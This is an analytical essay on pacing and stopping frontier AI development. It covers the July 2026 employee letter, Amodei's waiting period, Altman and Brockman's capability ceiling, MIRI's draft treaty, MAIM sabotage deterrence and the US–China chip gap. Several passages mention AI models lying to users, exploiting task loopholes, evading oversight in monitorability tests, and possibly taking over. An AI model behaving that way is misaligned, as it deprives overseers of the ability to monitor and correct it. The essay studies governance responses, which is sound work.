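The talks between Washington and Beijing don't address the speed of AI development, but many of the people who build the systems want some shared control over it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace. They didn't call for a pause or specify when the tools should be used.

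Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but the signatories' comments show how little they agreed on. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. The letter is good evidence that senior researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

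### Why one company can't do it alone

The signatories' reason for acting together was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, gives an example. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

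A company that acts alone can remove only its own share of the danger. Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Suppose each of five laboratories independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is about 23%. Eliminating the risk at one laboratory lowers the total to about 19%, while halving it at all five lowers the total to about 12%.

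In his September essay, Amodei treated the attack on Hugging Face as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would have companies use the time to improve their monitoring, containment and research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. They would also study what happens inside models and develop tests that a model can't easily evade.

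He proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek an agreement with China. The second step might need a limited exemption from competition law. In his essay of 30 November, he turned much of this into five principles for American legislation.

### Who would be bound, and by whom

All the proposals in the table are Amodei's except the limit relative to people, which comes from Altman and Brockman.

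| Proposal | Who would be bound | Who would enforce it | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Frontier companies; Anthropic has already volunteered | A law would guarantee access; evaluators would check and report | Unsafe practices and broken promises that outsiders can't see |
| Mandatory testing | Frontier companies | Government agencies or organisations they license | Biological attacks, hacking and loss of control |
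| Power to block training, internal use or release | Frontier companies | The government, through a defined procedure | A model too dangerous to build or use, even inside the company |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Frontier companies with a significantly more capable model | A qualified agency, which could lengthen the wait | Automated research that outruns human understanding |
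| Limits on how far AI may exceed people | Every frontier laboratory | Nobody named | AI that people can't control even if it is well aligned |
| Agreement with China | Both countries and, through them, their companies | The two governments, if they can solve verification | A race between states, and secret cheating |

The legislation would also require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that a company could easily game such a report. He argues that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law while keeping a separate policy for its real decisions.

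Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators could check the reports. They would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings, subject to limited restrictions. But thezvi thinks the laboratories have not yet given evaluators employee-like access, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei, gives an example. In November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders had to take the central finding largely on trust.

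The power to block internal training would reach much further than ordinary product regulation, which usually starts when a company sells something. A laboratory could lose control of a model it never meant to sell. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recalls the 18-day shutdown of two Anthropic models in June, which showed how blunt such power can be without a settled procedure. Amodei asks for such a procedure, as Anthropic did at the time. Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He sees more promise in capping the compute companies use for AI research, which would require officials to measure computing power instead of judging whether a model is safe.

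Hassabis proposed a standards body in an essay in July. Such a body could write the tests that every laboratory uses, which would answer OpenAI's complaint about not knowing what rivals do. But its standards would be voluntary unless a law or regulator required laboratories to follow them.

### A ceiling relative to people

Altman and Brockman propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They would let the limits rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. They also want developers to show that safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

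The second idea is close to Amodei's fifth principle, which would block the training or use of models that pass certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. The first idea goes further than Amodei's principle, which would presumably let a company that solved alignment keep going. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman added that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

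OpenAI suggests measuring a limit by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model predicts a passage of N words one at a time and gives the correct words probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N) raised to the power −1/N. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. Scores are comparable only if developers use the same text and divide it up in the same way.

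Perplexity is useful for measuring progress in pre-training, but awkward for measuring how far AI exceeds people. Models much weaker than today's already beat people at guessing the next word without being superintelligent. Post-training can also give a model new skills without improving its perplexity, and companies now spend much of their compute on it. A company could stay under a perplexity limit while its agents became far better at hacking or research, so the "other tests" are essential.

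The first threshold would depend on monitorability, roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. The written reasoning of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests of the model's ability to evade oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A strict rule on monitorability might therefore hold back OpenAI itself. But the memo sets no number or date. The limits would begin as promises, at step 4 on the six-step scale, and only if the other laboratories agreed to them.

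### How a waiting period slows automated research

Amodei's proposed waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. Today a company can use a new model to help develop its successor as soon as training ends. Under his rule, the company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model for that research, though it could keep using the previous one. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

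Suppose a new model takes 240 days of research at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the second model takes 120 days, the third 60 and the fourth 30. During a wait, the company works at half the speed the new model would allow, so each day of waiting delays the next model by half a day. The table shows the number of days from the start until each model is ready.

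| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Second | 360 | 367 | 390 |
| Third | 420 | 434 | 480 |
| Fourth | 450 | 471 | 540 |

After four models, the 60-day wait has delayed progress by 90 days. The wait also gives people at least 60 days to study each model before it shapes another. This matters most late in the process, when a company without this restriction could finish a fifth model in 15 days and immediately hand research over to it.

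More detailed estimates also suggest delays of months. In the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 (Gould and Bostock 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both sets of figures come from the same project's modelling, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right. Both fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. An agency could lengthen the wait, and would probably have to do so to gain that much time.

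In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland thinks that if Anthropic kept up even this wait throughout the rapid phase, it would do more than the company's six-week postponement of its next training run. He estimates the postponement's effect at two or three days, because research continues while the training run is on hold, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

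A legal wait would have at least two loopholes. First, it would apply only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", whereas Lifland's estimate generously assumes that it covers every small improvement. A company could reach the same model through ten modest upgrades, each too small to trigger the wait. Second, Anthropic's version would exempt safety research, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides for itself what counts. Even a company acting in good faith would find this hard to decide, because research that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also makes it a better research assistant.

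### Would the rules protect the companies that propose them?

Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". This is a familiar argument about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Much of the cost of complying with safety rules is the same for a large company as for a small one. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion and 25% from a start-up that brings in $200 million.

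Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a newcomer would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to threaten the leaders. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that regulating laboratories with "armies of lawyers" lets the incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei says nothing about how to align the officials who could switch AI off, though he has much to say about aligning AI itself.

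The choice of evaluators raises a similar suspicion. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, claims that the evaluators would come from a safety movement tied to Anthropic by funding and personal relationships. It cites no case of an evaluator going easy on the company, and METR's November finding was unflattering. Still, an AI company that helped choose its evaluators would face questions about their independence, as a bank would if it helped choose its supervisors.

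Critics also question the timing. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it "very suspicious" that American companies called for pacing just as cheap Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them. Anthropic published its second essay eleven days after going public. It had already disclosed a delay to the training run as a business risk in its October prospectus. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same delay as leadership on safety after the listing.

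David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argues that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he has no business running Anthropic. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the laboratories to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel, although Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July letter.

Amodei would answer Sacks with the second essay's argument that the probability of disaster from AI isn't fixed, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, a careful company does more good by staying in the race than by dropping out. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. But thezvi finds no explanation of how he would discover that, and a company worth over a trillion dollars has strong reasons not to discover it.

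Some of the plan fits poorly with the broader charge of capture. Incumbents seeking protection usually want a single national rule and a shield against lawsuits. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have obeyed the rules. He also wants the government to be able to stop his own company's training runs.

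Von Thun and Loke accept that the companies' worries are genuine, but argue that commercial motives are mixed in. Mixed motives don't make a rule bad. The chemical company DuPont dropped its opposition to international limits on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1986, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes, and the treaty that followed still protected the ozone layer. It matters more whether a rule would reduce the danger even if its supporters were entirely selfish, and whether somebody other than its supporters writes the details.

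Some of Amodei's critics think Anthropic is ahead and wants to lock others out, while others think it has fallen behind and wants its rivals to wait. Both could be partly true, since a company can trail Google and still fear cheaper models from China. But if any position in the race counts as a motive, we can't tell from Anthropic's position alone whether it is sincere.

Proposals that hurt the proposer most would be better evidence of its motives. A waiting period hurts a company more when its new model is a large advance on the last one. Self-interest would be a poor explanation if Anthropic pressed Congress for a 90-day wait just after training a model that put it well ahead, and a better one if the company's support changed with its place in the rankings. Lobbying over the text of a bill would also be evidence, especially if a company that praised testing in public worked in private to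 weaken the tests, or to extend them to small rivals that pose little danger.

Companies could also make their claims easier to check. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. A company could fix this by giving its evaluators a dated plan in advance. It could answer the objection about friendly evaluators by letting a government agency choose them. The stock market is a poor guide. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

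### Would pacing at home hand the lead to China?

Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up, and Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means. Besides the controls that angered Beijing in September, he wants better protection for model weights and secret training methods. He backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

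The effect of a slowdown on the American lead depends partly on what slows down. Delaying a model's release gives Chinese laboratories less to learn from, but the waiting period alone would not delay release. A company could sell a new model to the public while the law barred it from using that model in its own research. ChinaTalk describes a gray market in which overseas proxies resell access to Claude in China. A Chinese laboratory that bought access this way could use the new model for AI research weeks before the company that made it could. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning to hinder distillation, but customers can still see the steps an agent takes when it writes code, and those steps are valuable for training. A waiting period would be safer for the American lead if it also covered public release.

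Amodei's answer also works only if the slowdown is shorter than the lead. Lifland thinks safety will take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei makes agreement with China the last of his three steps and rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

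That objection would no longer apply if China stopped too. Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and either might lead him to oppose even a universal pause. As thezvi complains, he hasn't said whether he would want one.

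## Stopping superintelligence: a treaty, or deterrence by sabotage

Pacing gives companies more time to prepare for systems far more capable than people. Some of its critics think nobody should build such systems any time soon, however long companies prepare, but they disagree about how to prevent it. One camp wants a treaty that stops every country at once. The other doubts that rivals would comply, and relies on each country's fear that the others would sabotage its project.

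### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the case for stopping superintelligence most bluntly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that building it with anything like today's techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), by four of their colleagues, contains a draft treaty to prevent this.

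Their argument starts from how developers make AI. Nobody writes a model's behavior line by line, and nobody can tell from its billions or trillions of weights what it will do in a new situation. Developers already struggle to stop models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. They can correct such failures in a weak system and try again. But if a system could overpower humanity, the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

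The failures of current models show that training is unreliable, but they don't show that a more capable model would try to take over. Scher and colleagues answer that certainty isn't needed, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything.

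The case for banning superintelligence depends on enforcement as well as on how dangerous the technology is, because someone might break the ban. Suppose an open, careful project had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a secret, hurried one had a 30% chance. The ban would then reduce the danger only if the chance of a secret project building superintelligence were below one in three.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Over 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio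 and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with Steve Bannon, a former aide to Trump, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

The range of signatories suggests a ban could win support from both American parties. But most of them don't run AI companies and gave up nothing by signing. The statement also leaves open who would judge whether scientists agree and what would happen to a country that refused. In March 2023, the same institute called for a six-month halt to AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

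### What the draft treaty would limit

MIRI's draft treaty supplies the missing details. The treaty would have to cover the whole world, because Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, developers elsewhere would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

A model's capability depends on how much compute went into training it and how efficiently the training method used that compute. The draft limits both. It counts compute in operations, and it measures groups of chips against the H100, an Nvidia chip.

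| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
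| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only at a declared and monitored site; countries register these clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days |
| Moving AI chips | Any planned transfer | 14 days' notice and approval |

The ban would apply to models well below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the permitted compute. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, but nobody could improve them much. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

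Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect few individuals. Sixteen of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. A data center with 100,000 of them could pass that limit in under three hours, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors at the largest sites on the first day.

The limits on research are more intrusive. The draft would restrict work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading training across many small sites, and on designing better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. But a better training algorithm is harder for inspectors to find than uranium,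 because it may fit on a whiteboard. The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

They expect the halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, they would want researchers to have solved alignment problems for years, and experts to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse, and a single project under global monitoring to take the next steps.

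### Refusal, withdrawal and force

The treaty's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

If one country suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and could face up to 20 of these inspections a year. But each inspection would need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would also run their own intelligence efforts, with full access to the technical body's information. Those efforts could reveal a violation,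 but couldn't force a country to open a site.

A country that refused to comply would normally face sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans first. After that, the draft allows "protective actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centers. A member with credible evidence could act on its own, even against a country that never joined, and the council would review the action afterwards. Members would promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and a member under attack might deny the evidence.

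To leave the treaty, a country would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A great power seems unlikely to disarm in order to leave. If it expelled the inspectors instead, it could use a site with 100,000 H100s to complete a training run a thousand times the limit in about four months. Scher and colleagues accept this risk in order to keep the benefits of existing AI. They mention kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, but do not include them in the draft.

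The closest nuclear parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Almost every country joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea withdrew and did the same. The world has survived these failures partly because nuclear-armed states still have reason to fear retaliation. The draft treaty on superintelligence is based on the view that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to retaliate. It would therefore have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, which is why it allows the use of force.

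They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and sketch a gradual route. It starts with joint declarations and direct lines of communication, moves on to yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs, and introduces limits later. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in 2026 fits the early part of this route, but neither government has mentioned notice of training runs in its account of the deal. The full treaty would combine verified limits (step 5 on the six-step scale) with penalties (step 6).

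### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start with the threat of force and hope that agreements will follow. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers.

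Hendrycks and colleagues share the premise of *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals have reason to attack a project that threatens their survival. Rivals couldn't rely on a promise that the owner of a superintelligence would use it peacefully, and even allies would be in danger if the owner lost control of it. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the likelihood of an attack as a danger of racing, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to use it to discourage racing.

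The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. MAIM works only if AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a strike. A government also has to act on a guess about where unfinished research will lead, rather than retaliate for an attack that has already happened.

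One part of the nuclear parallel is more convincing. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, which kept both countries vulnerable and gave each less reason to build more missiles. Under MAIM, states would similarly limit how heavily they protect their AI projects, so that rivals still believe they can stop those projects.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to the effort to stop Iran from building a bomb. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but the programme continued, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. So sabotage can delay a programme for years without ending it. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered destroying China's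 nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about it, but they let China test its bomb in 1964. Under MAIM, an American or Chinese leader would be deciding whether to attack a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads or more.

### Can the threat work?

For MAIM to work, a rival has to detect a superintelligence project early and be able to stop it without starting a war, and both sides need some idea of what would provoke an attack.

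Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy to find, since they need enormous data centers that give off a lot of heat, and most laboratories have lax security. But finding a data center doesn't reveal what it is being used for, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions and to design a new model within a single day. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks.

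The commentary also questions whether the threat would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may have little reason to stop. Suppose holding back is worth 5 to a state, dominance is worth 10, and sabotage succeeds 80% of the time. If sabotage only returns the state to 5, carrying on is worth 6 on average, which is more than holding back, so the threat doesn't deter it.

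To deter the state, sabotage would have to leave it more than 1.25 worse off than if it had held back. Having wasted tens of billions of dollars on data centers might be enough. If sabotage worked only half the time, it would have to leave the state more than 5 worse off, which is the full value of holding back. So the objection is correct in principle, but it matters much less if sabotage is reliable.

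False alarms also weaken the threat. Suppose rivals sabotage 80% of real bids for dominance and 30% of harmless projects, doing the same damage in each case. The extra loss needed to deter a bid rises from 1.25 to 2, because a state that holds back may be sabotaged anyway.

David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, also doubts that sabotage would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even then, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored every warning, others would learn that its intentions were hostile. This is a weaker claim than saying the threat would deter the rival, and learning that a rival is hostile could make war more likely.

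On escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This argument has some merit, and Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also treats the race itself as a source of instability. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a series of small steps to warn a rival before anyone takes a large one. But leaders who expect sabotage may see it in ordinary failures, such as the software bugs that sometimes crash large training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out an attack, but the victim's response will depend on whom it blames.

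*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM, unlike the stag hunt, doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium. Taken literally, this is too strong, because any game with a finite number of players and options has an equilibrium, though the players may have to choose at random. But when neither side can see what the other is doing, neither can safely stick to one course. If a state never races, its rival has no reason to sabotage it. Once the rival stops preparing sabotage, racing becomes attractive, and then so does sabotage. This makes miscalculation more likely. Good information would largely solve the problem, because a rival could then sabotage only the projects that crossed the line.

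Hendrycks and Khoja would draw that line at fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation without people. Abecassis objects that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. They answer that it would take months or years under most projections, and that monitoring would allow states to draw an earlier line if necessary. They also think a line can be somewhat vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American grid. However, a laboratory could remove the last human from its research without anyone outside noticing, whereas everyone would notice a blackout.

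Events in 2026 showed how blurred this line is. In November METR attributed most of the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress to AI doing AI research, though people still directed the work. Beijing's public response to the American laboratories that year was to hold talks and complain about chip controls and containment. Chinese leaders may have thought the line was still far off, or they may not think in these terms at all. An American company couldn't tell which, so it couldn't know when to stop.

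Some RAND researchers would rather make countries less afraid of coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War. Missile submarines, for example, could survive an attack, so a country that had them had less reason to fire first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war.

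Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects stay vulnerable. If the United States protected its data centers, China might conclude that it had to strike before the protections were finished. Resilience would also help little if superintelligence could defeat every defense. It makes more sense if superintelligence would give one country a large advantage that its rivals could survive.

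### A government that isn't afraid

No outside power can force the United States or China to sign a treaty, so both would have to want one, and at present neither does. Trump opposes international regulation of AI, and a Chinese state-affiliated think tank has ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. They add that a government could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment, terrorism or fear of a rival's dominance.

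A government that isn't persuaded by any of this would mostly notice what it was giving up. The United States would lose much of its advantage in training new models. China would have to accept that Americans could keep running better existing models on more chips. Smaller countries would have a more practical reason to join, because the treaty denies AI chips to countries that don't. But a country that joined only for the chips might do the minimum to enforce the ban, and its researchers' ideas could spread to countries that were trying to comply.

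MAIM has an advantage here, because even a state that thinks superintelligence is safe may hold back if it expects sabotage. But its rival has to fear superintelligence enough to risk a war. Abecassis and two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, doubt that governments have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks. That makes it likely that states would be able to carry out the sabotage, but political leaders would have to order it. If Beijing considers the danger small, Washington has little reason to fear a Chinese attack on its data centers, and vice versa.

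The two plans are more similar than they look. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that fear of sabotage will push states toward inspections and enforceable agreements, because rivals who distrust each other would reject an unenforceable halt. MIRI's treaty uses sabotage as a fallback if inspections fail. The plans differ on whether governments should agree on limits before threatening one another, and on how far AI development may go. The treaty would stop most progress well below the frontier, while MAIM would allow competition to continue until a state made a bid for dominance.

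### When AI needs less compute

Both plans depend on dangerous AI needing a lot of chips. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed to about a seventh on its own.

At the usual rate of algorithmic progress, a project that needs 100,000 H100s today would need about 1,200 in four years and fewer than 140 in six. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. By the same arithmetic, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² after a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without telling the authorities.

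The treaty would restrict research into better algorithms and lower the thresholds if progress continues anyway. If the research ban slowed yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the same hundredfold fall would take about 25 years. If the ban failed, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

MAIM has no general ban on such research, so the projects it targets would become smaller and more numerous. The best-equipped projects would probably still reach superintelligence first, so the threat of sabotage would stay relevant for a while. But if the threat held them back for long enough, smaller projects would come within reach of superintelligence too. Hendrycks and Khoja present MAIM as a way to gain some years while states build a more verifiable system, and this trend limits how many years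 they have.

Progress since 2025 has created a more immediate problem for the treaty. The draft mainly controls training. It lets people keep running existing models because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate much of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people use them. If METR's finding about Anthropic is right, models may already be able to do this. Inspectors would then need to know whether a model was writing a customer's software or looking for a better training algorithm. Companies and governments would find such inspections much harder to accept than a count of their chips.

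## How large is the American lead, and do chip controls preserve it?

How long the United States could slow down without falling behind China depends on how large its lead is and whether it can stop China from catching up. Since October 2022, the US government has been trying to limit China's chips through export controls, without a treaty like MIRI's that would limit everyone's.

### What the estimates measure

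Most estimates of the lead in capability fall between four months and a year. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. ChinaTalk estimates a lead of six to seven months, and Amodei estimates six to twelve.

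Researchers usually estimate the lead by comparing the dates when American and Chinese models reach the same score. If an American model reaches a score in January and a Chinese model reaches it in June, the estimated lead is five months. The estimate would be the same even if the American laboratory made a breakthrough in May that China would need two years to copy, because it only measures how long China took to match the January model.

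Epoch's figure is only a rough guide to China's position. The strongest open-weight models have lately been Chinese, but American companies also release open-weight models, and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed. AISI's comparison is more direct, but it covers only two models and one kind of work. A lab that focuses on coding could be close to the frontier in hacking but much further behind in biology.

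Outsiders can also test only the models they have access to. When Anthropic held back Mythos, a comparison of released models would have understated its lead. A Chinese company could also hold back a model, which would make the American lead look larger than it is. Distillation probably makes the follower look closer than it is, since a model trained on a leader's answers may match the leader on familiar questions but do worse on new ones. The four-month estimate seems more likely to be too low than too high.

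### The gap in computing power

Test scores don't measure how many copies of a model its owner can run. If two laboratories have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that laboratory can put ten times as many AI agents to work on research.

American export law compares chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

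A multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number, and including it stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

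SemiAnalysis forecasts that China will have enough memory in 2026 for at most 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips. At about 12,800 TPP each, those chips would total 3.8 billion TPP, the same as about 71,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. If a B300 costs about $50,000, that many would cost $3.6 billion. Nvidia takes in that much in about three days, based on the $115.8 billion it took in during a single quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

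The comparison leaves out Huawei's stocks of foreign memory and China's other chipmakers, but these would have to raise the total many times over to close the gap. TPP also doesn't measure how fast chips fetch data and pass it to one another, which often limits a large training run.

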